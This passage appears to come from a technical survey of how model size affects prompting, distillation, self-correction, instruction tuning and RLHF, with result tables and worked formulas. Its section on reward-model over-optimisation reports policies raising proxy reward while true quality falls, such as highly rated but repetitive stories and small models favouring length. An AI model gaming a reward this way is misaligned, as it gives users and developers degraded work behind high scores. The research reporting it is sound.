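Three to five sizes per family are too few to show the shape of a curve. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, point out that a smooth but steep rise can look like a jump when there are only five models across many orders of magnitude. They pooled 77 pretrained models from 21 families instead. From standard benchmark scores they extracted three numbers per model, which together captured about 97% of the variation, and called these the model's capabilities, $S$. Their approach amounts to two equations:

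$$\log\frac{Y}{1-Y} \approx \alpha + \beta \cdot S, \qquad S \approx \nu_f + \theta_f \log C$$

Here $Y$ is the score on the task of interest and $C$ is training compute. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the task and on whether the model receives the enhancement. The values of $\nu_f$ and $\theta_f$ depend on the model family $f$, because some families turn compute into capability more efficiently than others.

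To test this on enhancements, Ruan and colleagues fitted separate curves relating capability to GSM8K scores under plain prompting, step-by-step prompting, and a majority vote over five step-by-step answers. They fitted the curves on the 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, then predicted the scores of the 30 models trained with more. To avoid circularity, they left GSM8K out of the benchmarks that defined capability. The curves predicted the stronger models' scores fairly accurately in all three conditions, and much better than curves based on size or training compute alone. The benefit of step-by-step prompting rose steeply with capability, while the added benefit of voting rose less.

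If the gain is the distance between two smooth curves, they may still cross at a point where harm turns into help, but the change there is gradual. The threshold a researcher reports is then the first tested model at which the gain exceeds the noise, so it depends on which sizes were available and how many questions the test had. In the PaLM family, for example, the actual threshold could lie anywhere between 8 and 62 billion parameters. The second equation also implies that two families can reach the same capability with very different amounts of compute, so a threshold expressed in parameters or compute shouldn't carry over between families.

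### How the threshold moved

By 2026, models far below the supposed minimum size were solving these problems. Kaliaperumal (2026), in *From BERT to Frontier Agents*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, four worked examples and tested it on 100 GSM8K problems. It solved 58, about the same share as PaLM had solved in 2022 with 360 times as many parameters. The two models closest to it in size in the 2022 table had solved 0.5% and 1.9% when prompted to reason step by step. With only 100 problems, the 95% interval runs from 48% to 67%. GSM8K has also been public since 2021, so later training data may include some of its problems. The experiment did not test the model with direct answers, so it doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

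Developers also began to train small models on the long reasoning of larger ones, a form of distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). This has limits, as Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found when they fine-tuned ten models on solutions to 7,500 competition mathematics problems. Each model learned either from the long, self-questioning solutions of a reasoning model or from the short solutions of an ordinary one. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

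| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | +1.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | +4.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | +13.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 15.8 | 19.5 | −3.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 32.5 | 33.1 | −0.6 |
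| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 35.2 | 31.5 | +3.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 58.2 | 54.3 | +3.8 |

In both families, the difference changes sign between 3 billion parameters and 7 or 8 billion. Some of the differences near that point are very small. One of the five benchmarks has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by 0.7 points, which is more than the difference for the 3-billion-parameter Llama. The table compares two kinds of training with each other, so a negative difference doesn't show that long reasoning made a small model worse than it was before fine-tuning.

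Li and colleagues could change the result without changing model size. When they mixed one part long solutions with four parts short ones, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. Long solutions also hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter version that already had extra mathematics training much less than they hurt the general version. Li and colleagues suspect that small models struggle partly because they know too little about the subject to follow a strong reasoner.

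Small reasoning models in 2026 still get less out of their reasoning than larger ones. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied eight models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families, the smallest with 0.6 billion parameters. Even the small ones often wrote "wait" or "hmm" and reconsidered. To measure whether this helped, Lee and colleagues continued the reasoning eight times from such a word and eight times from the same point with all such words banned. The benefit of reconsidering increased substantially with model size. Larger models also generally made better use of relevant information that the researchers inserted into failed attempts.

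Training changed how well the small models used help. Lee and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to send questions, while it reasoned, to stronger models that were not shown the original problem. On 1,158 hard problems, the share it solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 21.2% to 46.0%, compared with 41.6% for the ordinary 14-billion-parameter model. For an 8-billion-parameter version, the share rose from 34.2% to 51.8%. The smaller model gained more, both in points and in log-odds, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

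Tool use by the smallest models depends heavily on the scaffold around them. The smallest model Wang and Huang tested, which is close to the size at which Toolformer first showed a benefit, failed almost completely with mini-swe-agent but did fairly well with Mingbird.

The thresholds in these experiments are therefore better understood as levels of skill than as model sizes. Adding parameters is one way to make a skill reliable, but better training or an easier interface can do the same for a much smaller model. Size still matters when training is held fixed, as Li and colleagues show in two model families. But the 100-billion-parameter minimum for step-by-step prompting applied to particular models from 2022, and newer models need the prompt less because many reason step by step without it.

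## Self-correction in weak and strong models

A model that reasons step by step can still make an early mistake and carry it through to the answer. Self-correction means having the model review its answer and write a new one, and many agent scaffolds include this step, called reflection. Researchers use the term for three different procedures. In unaided self-correction, the model relies only on its own judgement. In self-correction with outside feedback, the model revises after a failed test or a search result shows that something is wrong. In trained self-correction, developers have fine-tuned the model to revise well.

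### Repaired and spoiled answers

Revision repairs some wrong answers and spoils some right ones. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

$$(1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

Suppose a model notices half of its wrong answers and gets 40% of those right at the second attempt, so that $r$ is 20%. It also mistrusts 5% of its right answers and replaces each of them with a wrong one, so that $s$ is 5%. Out of 100 questions, this gives:

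| Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 8 | 3 | 65 |
| 90 | 2 | 4.5 | 87.5 |

Suppose a model that reviews its answers corrects 20% of the wrong ones ($r$) and makes 5% of the right ones wrong ($s$). Reviewing then raises accuracy by 5 points if the model starts at 60%, but lowers it by 2.5 points if the model starts at 90%. The break-even accuracy is $r/(r+s)$, here 80%. If both rates stayed the same, further rounds of revision would move accuracy towards 80% from any starting point.

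A stronger model therefore needs better judgement just to avoid losing points. If self-correction fixes 20% of wrong answers, a model that starts at 60% accuracy gains as long as it spoils fewer than 13% of its right answers, while one that starts at 90% must spoil fewer than 2.2%. Perfect outside feedback removes this problem because the model then leaves every right answer unchanged.

### Revision without outside feedback

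Early results on self-correction looked very good. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Across seven tasks, the average gains work out to 13.5 points for GPT-3.5, 17.7 for ChatGPT and 25.0 for GPT-4, so stronger models apparently benefited more.

But these averages mix different measures. The largest gain in the study, GPT-4's rise from 25.4% to 74.6% on dialogue, means that its revised replies won 74.6% of their comparisons with the originals. On GSM8K, the school word problems from the previous section, none of the three models gained more than 0.2 points. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain on these problems exceeded 5 points.

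Self-Refine failed on a weaker model, Vicuna-13B. The model couldn't reliably write feedback in the required format, and when Madaan and colleagues supplied correct feedback, it often repeated its old answer or made up a conversation. They suspect that Vicuna's training on conversations caused this, so the failure may not be due to size. For the stronger models, by contrast, they examined 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics and traced 94% to bad feedback and 6% to bad rewriting.

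Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, then showed that revision could do considerable harm. They asked four models to answer, review the answer and answer again. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and the last column shows what happened when the researchers stopped the revision as soon as an answer was correct:

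| Model | Test | First answer | One revision | Two revisions | Stopped when correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 70 billion | GSM8K | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | – |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | CommonsenseQA | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonsenseQA | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
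| GPT-4 Turbo | CommonsenseQA | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 | – |
| GPT-4 | CommonsenseQA | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 85.5 |

Some earlier papers reported gains from self-correction that used the correct answers in this way, which sets the spoil rate to zero. Even random guessing looks like self-correction under that rule. CommonsenseQA has five options per question, so if GPT-3.5 had picked at random among the options it hadn't yet tried, two rounds would have raised its accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%.

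When the models revised their answers without access to the correct ones, every model lost accuracy on both tests. On CommonsenseQA the two weaker models lost far more than the two versions of GPT-4. Whether weaker models lose more is less clear on GSM8K, where GPT-4 lost 6.5 points and GPT-3.5 only 1.2. GPT-4 had little to gain there because it initially made fewer than five mistakes per 100 problems, and it must have changed at least 6.8% of its right answers to wrong ones. Huang and colleagues tested all models except GPT-3.5 on only 200 questions per test, so GPT-4 Turbo's loss of 1.5 points on GSM8K amounts to three problems. The wording of the review request also affected accuracy. With three different wordings, Llama 2 scored between 43.5% and 58.0% on GSM8K after one revision, all below its original 62%.

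Huang and colleagues also found that a poor first prompt can make revision look useful. One of the Self-Refine tasks was to write text using 20 to 30 given words, and revision raised ChatGPT's coverage of those words from 44% to 67%. But the first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of the words. When Huang and colleagues added that request, the first attempt covered 81.8%, and revision lowered coverage to 75.1%.

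Extra samples can mislead in the same way. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised each other's answers reached 83.0% on GSM8K using nine responses in total, while a majority vote over nine responses reached 88.2%.

### The generation-verification gap

Revision requires both judging an answer and writing a better one. *Mind the Gap* (2024) tests only the judging. A model rates many of its own answers, and the researchers keep only those it rates highly. The generation-verification gap is the accuracy of the answers they keep minus the accuracy of all the answers.

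Suppose, as in the example above, that a model accepts 95% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. If it answers correctly 60% of the time, 74% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 14 points. If it answers correctly 90% of the time, 94.5% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 4.5 points, whereas revision would have lowered accuracy by 2.5 points. Selection is safer because when the model rejects a right answer, other right answers usually remain.

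A model that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has no gap, however accurate its own answers are. One would expect this on questions of pure recall. A model that remembers the wrong date for a battle has nothing to check it against, whereas it can check the solution of an equation by substituting it back.

For the Qwen1.5 family, *Mind the Gap* reports the following relative gaps on GSM8K, in percent, for three ways of asking the model to rate its answers:

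| Parameters | Multiple-choice verdict | Verdict after reasoning | Score after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.62 | −0.07 | −0.01 |
| 1.8 billion | 2.36 | 1.04 | 0.95 |
| 4 billion | 4.55 | 2.26 | 2.14 |
| 7 billion | 7.46 | 3.98 | 1.84 |
| 14 billion | −6.09 | 1.79 | 1.69 |
| 32 billion | −2.30 | 3.07 | 1.84 |
| 72 billion | 4.61 | 3.43 | 2.47 |

The smallest model's ratings don't separate its right answers from its wrong ones. The gap then grows with size, and so with pretraining compute, up to 4 or 7 billion parameters. Beyond that it doesn't rise steadily, and with the multiple-choice method, using the 14-billion-parameter model's own ratings makes its results worse. Factors other than size also matter, since the 0.5-billion-parameter model of the next generation, Qwen2, has a gap of 3.01 with the same method.

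### Feedback from tests and people

Running code gives a model reliable feedback. The model revises only programs that fail a test, so revision can't break a program that passes them all. But the model could use the same compute to write new programs instead, so revision is worthwhile only if a revised program is more likely to pass than a new one.

*Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared repairing failed programs with writing fresh ones. A model wrote several programs, received the error messages of those that failed, explained what had gone wrong and wrote repaired versions. On 300 problems from the APPS dataset, GPT-4 did best when it started from many different programs. Ten programs with one repair each gave 1.05 times the success rate of 20 fresh programs, while two programs with ten repairs each gave 0.97 times the success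 rate of 22 fresh ones. Counting generated text instead of programs led to similar conclusions.

Stronger models did not always benefit more from repairing their programs. On APPS, repair with GPT-4 beat fresh sampling by up to 8% in relative terms, while GPT-3.5 gained only slightly, and only with many starting programs. On the easier HumanEval problems, the weaker Code Llama gained up to 10%, and GPT-3.5, already close to the ceiling, gained up to 3%. Olausson and colleagues explain that stronger models are better both at repairing programs and at writing correct ones from scratch, and it is hard to predict which effect will be larger.

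Better feedback helped more consistently. When GPT-4 explained the errors and GPT-3.5 made the repairs, the pair beat both GPT-3.5 repairing alone and fresh sampling at every budget. Olausson and colleagues also asked 16 programmers to comment on 40 programs that GPT-4 had got wrong. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time with its own explanations and 52.6% of the time with the programmers'. On competition-level problems, the rate rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. A failed test shows that a program is wrong but not why, and GPT-4's explanations were plainly inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the programmers.

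### Training models to correct themselves

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that its reinforcement learning method, SCoRe, was the first of the methods it compares to produce a significant gain from trained self-correction. On the competition problems of the MATH dataset, the trained model scored 4.4 points higher on its second attempt than on its first, even though training had also left it fewer first-attempt mistakes to correct.

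Most of the improvement came from spoiling fewer correct answers. The spoiled share fell from 15.8% in the untrained model to 1.4%, while the repair rate rose from 9.5% to 14.5%. By the formula above, these changes raise the break-even accuracy from below 40% to around 90%. On HumanEval, revision added 12.2 points, about 9 more than for the untrained model.

Fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and corrected answers worked almost as well as SCoRe when the task was to repair a fixed set of faulty programs. But it made the model worse at correcting its own programs, which suggests that a model needs training on its own mistakes.

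A later approach trains the model to give a better first answer, so that it needs no separate revision. In *Better, Faster*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2026) had models write ten solutions to each training question and trained them on the solutions that reached the known answer. By checking against the known answers, they also found that a failed solution can reach the right answer partway through and then move away from it, which is spoiling within a single chain of reasoning. In such cases they cut the solution at the right answer and had the model finish from there.

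After three rounds, the best version of the method raised scores on medical exam questions by 12.8, 11.6 and 8.0 points for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. On GSM8K, it raised them by 14.1, 10.4 and 8.6 points. Measured in points, the gains shrink with model size on both benchmarks, but in log-odds they shrink on the medical questions (0.52, 0.47 and 0.36) and grow on GSM8K (0.70, 0.73 and 0.86). Self-generated training data doesn't always help. One round of STaR, an older method that samples only one solution per question, lowered the smallest model's medical score from 38.1% to 36.0%.

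### Self-review in 2026

Unaided revision remains unreliable for small models. In *GitOfThoughts*, Shekar, H S and Krishnan (2026) tried several ways of using extra computation on graduate-level science questions with the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. None reliably beat a single answer, and revision sometimes made correct answers wrong. Their samples were too small to detect modest effects, since the single-answer score on 20 questions varied between 55% and 65% across identical runs.

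Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, compared self-review across four levels of model strength. The task was to predict which molecules a chemist could combine to make a given product. One copy of a model proposed each step, and a second copy approved or replaced it before the computer carried it out. In the unguided version the reviewer had only its own judgement. In the guided version it also had notes that another model had prepared from failures on training tasks, including reminders to check chemical structures with software. A fourth condition built the same guidance into the scaffold as tools, instructions and automatic checks, with no reviewer. The scores are percentages of 100 tasks, with the strongest model first:

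| Model | No review | Unguided review | Guided review | Guidance in the scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50 | 53 | 67 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31 | 30 | 60 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33 | 32.3 | 57 | 58 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 16 | 12 | 36 | 48 |

Unguided review changed the scores by +3, −1, −0.7 and −4 points. This fits the idea that stronger models review themselves better, but each change is small enough to be due to chance. Ye and colleagues also tested the two strongest models on spreadsheet work and on tasks involving several apps. Across all three kinds of task, unguided review raised their average only from 68.6% to 69.2%.

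Guided review added 17, 29, 24 and 20 points, so every model gained a lot, but the gains showed no steady trend with model strength. Strength made more difference to whether guidance worked better in review or in the scaffold. Guided review beat scaffold guidance by 1 and 4 points for the two strongest models, but was 1 point worse for the third and 12 points worse for the weakest. The weakest model replaced 66% of the steps it reviewed, and Ye and colleagues judge that its edits did more harm than good. The size of the 12-point difference is uncertain because it comes from single runs on 100 tasks and is less than two standard errors if the runs are independent.

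Feedback has a better-supported effect on self-correction in reasoning and programming tasks than model strength or training. Correct answers, human explanations and tested guidance helped both weak and strong models, while stronger models without such help often gained little or nothing from revising. Training can produce a model that revises well without feedback at the time of use, but SCoRe and the method of Zhong and colleagues both rely on outside information during training about which answers are right. Strength still matters because a model must be able to follow feedback, which Vicuna-13B often could not, and because a weak model does better when the scaffold applies the guidance for it.

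## Instruction tuning and preference tuning across model sizes

A model can review its own answer on request only if it follows requests, and a model that has only been pretrained often doesn't. It continues text, so it may answer a question with more questions of the same kind. Developers change this with instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on examples of instructions and good responses, and with preference tuning, which trains the model towards responses that people prefer or a reward model scores highly. Early studies reached different conclusions about whether small or large models gain more from this training, partly because they measured different things.

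### Instruction tuning on many tasks

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, tuned a pretrained LaMDA model with 137 billion parameters as follows:

1. They collected 62 existing datasets and sorted them into twelve clusters by kind of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis.
2. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that phrase the task as an instruction. Some templates turned the task around, for example by asking for a film review instead of a judgement of one.
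3. They mixed the datasets and trained the model to produce the right responses.
4. To test the model on one kind of task, they left that whole cluster out of the training.

Instruction tuning used at most about 250 million tokens, one ten-thousandth of the 2.49 trillion in the pretraining collection. The resulting model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets with no worked examples in either model's prompt. The tuning helped little on tasks that amount to finishing a sentence, which a pretrained model already does.

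Wei, Bosma and colleagues then repeated the tuning at five model sizes, using about 40 tasks. Tuning substantially improved performance on unseen tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it at 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion. They suggested that learning about 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity, leaving none for new tasks.

*Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung et al., 2022) used about 1,800 tasks and found that tuning helped at every size tested. If the explanation above were right, adding tasks should have hurt small models even more. One possible reason it didn't is that a model can learn 40 tasks one by one but has to learn to read the instruction when there are 1,800. FLAN's scores on unseen tasks also rose as the number of training clusters went from one to seven, with no sign of levelling off. But besides adding tasks, Chung and colleagues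 tuned models from other families, PaLM and T5, and added worked reasoning to the training data.

The model family may matter a lot. In LaMDA models, step-by-step prompting also changed from harmful to helpful between 8 and 68 billion parameters, which could reflect a weakness of the smaller LaMDA models rather than a minimum size for instruction tuning.

Very small models benefit unevenly from instruction tuning. *CLASS-IT* (2025) tuned models pretrained on roughly as much text as a child encounters. Tuning helped somewhat when the models were then trained on a specific task, but less clearly without that training. The tests without further training covered grammar and facts rather than conversation, so they may not have measured what the tuning taught.

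### Preference tuning step by step

Instruction tuning needs examples of good responses, and it is often easier to recognise a good response than to write one. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used both abilities to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT:

1. Contractors wrote responses to some of about 13,000 training prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations.
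2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine responses. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number for each response.
3. The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model under training in this step the policy.

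The reward model turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer response $A$ to response $B$:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

A response with a reward 1 point higher than another's has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a 2-point lead raises that to 88%. The difference in reward is the log-odds that the higher-scoring response wins. Training adjusts the reward model to give higher probabilities to the choices people made.

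Because the reward model makes mistakes, a policy that only chased high scores could drift towards answers that exploit them. Step 3 therefore maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the policy gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_0$ is the probability that the starting model gives to it. If the policy makes an answer 100 times as likely as before, the logarithm is 4.6 and the penalty is $4.6\beta$. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is called the KL divergence, and it measures how far the policy has moved.

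Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used a very weak penalty, with $\beta$ set to 0.001. The divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty reduced the reward by less than 0.1. A reward difference of 0.1 raises the chance of winning a comparison from 50% to about 52.5%. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

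### Preference ratings, benchmark scores and instructions

Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT at 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. Raters preferred the smallest version to the untuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the largest version to the same GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. If the 1.3-billion and 175-billion models were pretrained on equal amounts of text, the compute-equivalent gain on this measure is over 100. The gain is so large partly because pretraining a larger model is an inefficient way to improve instruction following.

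However, preference tuning lowered GPT-3's scores on several benchmarks of reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and translation, a drop that researchers call the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this drop by mixing pretraining text into step 3, without lowering the preference ratings.

Bai and colleagues measured benchmark accuracy and preference ratings at seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Preference tuning lowered the small models' average accuracy on seven benchmarks. At 13 and 52 billion parameters, it raised accuracy on prompts without worked examples and left it unchanged on prompts with them. Preference ratings rose by roughly the same number of Elo points at every size, including the small models that lost accuracy, which corresponds to a roughly constant gain in the log-odds of winning a comparison.

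Model size may not be the only reason for the loss of accuracy. Bai and colleagues collected almost all of their comparisons on responses from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward models were trained on little text like that of the smaller models, and training the small policies was less stable.

Tuning's effect on truthfulness changed with model size in much the same way as its effect on the benchmarks. Preference tuning improved the scores of Bai and colleagues' large models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the improvement grew with size. InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3 at the larger sizes but slightly less truthful at 1.3 billion parameters.

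Following instructions is a third outcome, and good benchmark scores don't guarantee it. Ouyang and colleagues tuned the largest GPT-3 on FLAN's datasets, and raters preferred InstructGPT to that model 78% of the time. Classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically, made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. InstructGPT also met explicit constraints, such as a length limit, more often than GPT-3, but that result combines all three model sizes. FLAN's unseen tasks do allow a comparison by size, but a model can fail them by misinterpreting the instruction or by lacking the knowledge to answer.

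### Over-optimising a reward model

The penalty is meant to prevent over-optimisation, in which the policy's reward keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which the researchers used to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies against the smaller models and scored the answers with the large one.

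The score from the large model first rose and then fell. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, it followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

where $a$ describes the early benefit and $b$ describes how quickly the reward model's errors erode it. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{a/b-1}$, with a height of $b\,e^{a/b-1}$. Gao and colleagues found that $a$ was almost the same for all reward models and that $b$ fell as they grew. In a made-up case with $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from $d = 2.7$ to $d = 4.5$ and raises it by about a third. A larger reward model thus allows more training before quality falls. Adding a KL penalty had no such benefit and worked much like stopping the training early.

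Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from training. But both policies peaked at nearly the same distance from their starting models, and both had nearly the same gap between the score they trained on and the score from the large reward model. This held with reward models of 12 million and 3 billion parameters. The larger policy's smaller gain therefore did not come from exploiting the reward model more.

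A newer experiment found that larger policies can start to decline earlier in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained Qwen3 models to write short stories. A judge with 4 billion parameters picked the better of two stories, and a separate 32-billion-parameter model, trained on readers' votes, rated the results. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, the 32-billion-parameter model's ratings peaked near the end of about 460 training steps for policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, around step 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and around step 130 for the 8-billion-parameter policy. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4-billion-parameter policy's rating from the judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 803 to 501.

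With a judge that gave its verdict directly, larger policies reached higher ratings, peaking at 1,013 for 0.6 billion parameters, 1,488 for 4 billion and 1,736 for 8 billion. These ratings don't measure gains over each policy's starting point. Gao and colleagues also located the peaks by distance from the starting model, while Raychev and colleagues located them by training steps, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

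High ratings did not guarantee good stories either. In one highly rated set, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. Training with the direct judges usually led to higher ratings, but when a different model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from the direct judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same kind of curve when models learned directly from preferences. It also found that smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

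### Whether a fixed reward model explains shrinking gains

The clearest evidence that larger policies gain less comes from Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*. They trained policies with 9, 32 and about 200 billion parameters and tested them on mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain fell from 4.4 points for the smallest policy to 1.9 for the largest. Beside the earlier results, it looks like this:

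| Study | Model sizes | Reward model | Measure | Effect of tuning as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei, Bosma and colleagues | 422 million to 137 billion | None | Unseen tasks | Harmful up to 8 billion, helpful from 68 billion |
| Ouyang and colleagues | 1.3 to 175 billion | 6 billion | Human preference | Positive throughout; 85% win rate at 175 billion |
| Bai and colleagues | 13 million to 52 billion | Up to 52 billion | Human preference | Roughly constant |
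| Bai and colleagues | 13 million to 52 billion | Up to 52 billion | Benchmarks without examples | Harmful for small models, helpful at 13 and 52 billion |
| Gao and colleagues | 1.2 and 6 billion | 12 million and 3 billion | Score from a 6-billion reward model | Shrinks |
| Hou and colleagues | 9 to 200 billion | 32 billion | Reasoning benchmarks | Shrinks from 4.4 to 1.9 points |

A ceiling on the scores probably doesn't explain the decline that Hou and colleagues found. Their smallest policy started at an average of about 32% on the three tests and gained 4.4 points, a shift of about 0.2 in log-odds. The largest policy gained only 1.9 points. For the same shift to produce that gain, it would have to start at about 88%, which is very unlikely for a 2024 model on tests this hard.

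Hou and colleagues suspected that inaccurate reward models were the cause. A reward model that doesn't grow with the policy may be unable to distinguish a good answer from a slightly better one. But a larger policy's answers may also differ less in quality, so there is less to gain from choosing the best one. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), training against a reward model behaves much like using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a bell curve.

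A simplified version of that picture separates the two causes. Let the quality of a policy's answers have standard deviation $\sigma$, and let the reward model add independent errors with standard deviation $\tau$. Picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers then raises true quality, on average, by

$$1.77\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

With $\sigma$ and $\tau$ both at 1, the gain is 1.25. If a larger policy's answers vary only half as much, the gain drops to about 0.4 with the same reward model. With a perfect reward model, the gains would be 1.77 and 0.88. A better reward model would therefore help both policies and make the decline proportionally smaller, but the larger policy would still gain less.

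The experiments indicate that using a reward model smaller than the policy does not fully explain why larger policies gain less. Hou and colleagues repeated their comparison with a reward model of about 200 billion parameters, as large as their largest policy, and the gains still shrank as policies grew. Gao and colleagues found that the larger policy gained less with both of their reward models, although one was 250 times the size of the other. InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model was enough to produce a large gain in preference for a 175-billion-parameter policy.

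Bai and colleagues compared using one reward model for all policies with using reward models that grow with the policy. When every policy trained against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model, reward rose at about the same rate at all policy sizes, relative to how far the policy had moved from its starting point. When each policy instead trained against a reward model of its own size, the policies with small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter one. Matching the sizes therefore favours large policies because it gives small policies worse reward models.

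Larger reward models improve the policies trained on them, though not equally on all tasks. Tuning raised the average score of Hou and colleagues' smallest policy on five benchmarks from 50.7 to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model and to 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one, but the smaller reward model did better on a separate test of general preferences. Raychev and colleagues found that replacing a 4-billion-parameter direct judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the 4-billion-parameter policy's peak rating from 1,488 to 1,719, almost as much as doubling the size of the policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models from 7 to 72 billion parameters on one 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest gave the best style-corrected chat scores and about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics contest than the smallest, but programming scores differed by less than 1%. The smallest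 reward model led to longer answers.

Size is also an imperfect guide to how good a reward model is. *RM-R1* (2025) cites two families in which reward models with 20 and 27 billion parameters did no better than ones with 7 and 8 billion. Its own reward models, which reason before they judge, gained more from training as their size increased from 7 to 32 billion parameters. But training with reasoning judges doesn't always produce better policies. In experiments by Raychev and colleagues, reasoning judges were more accurate than direct judges on a fixed set of stories, yet the policies trained with them were rated lower in seven of eight comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of the lower ratings.

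Large policies can still gain from a better training recipe. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), selecting training prompts more carefully and training on mathematics and programming first substantially improved both a small model and a larger one. This doesn't show that the gains stay constant as models grow. Most of these newer experiments vary the reward model or the recipe rather than the size of the policy, so the evidence for shrinking gains at around 200 billion parameters still comes from Hou and colleagues' 2024 models.

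## How much fine-tuning data larger models need

Most of the size comparisons so far gave every model the same training examples, but the number of examples a model needs may depend on its size. The claim that larger models need fewer examples to reach a given level of performance is easy to confuse with the claim that larger models improve more from the same examples.

Suppose 1,000 examples raise a small model's score from 30% to 60% and a large model's from 55% to 70%. The large model needs fewer examples to reach 60%, but it gains 15 points from the full set, while the small model gains 30.

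### The transfer law

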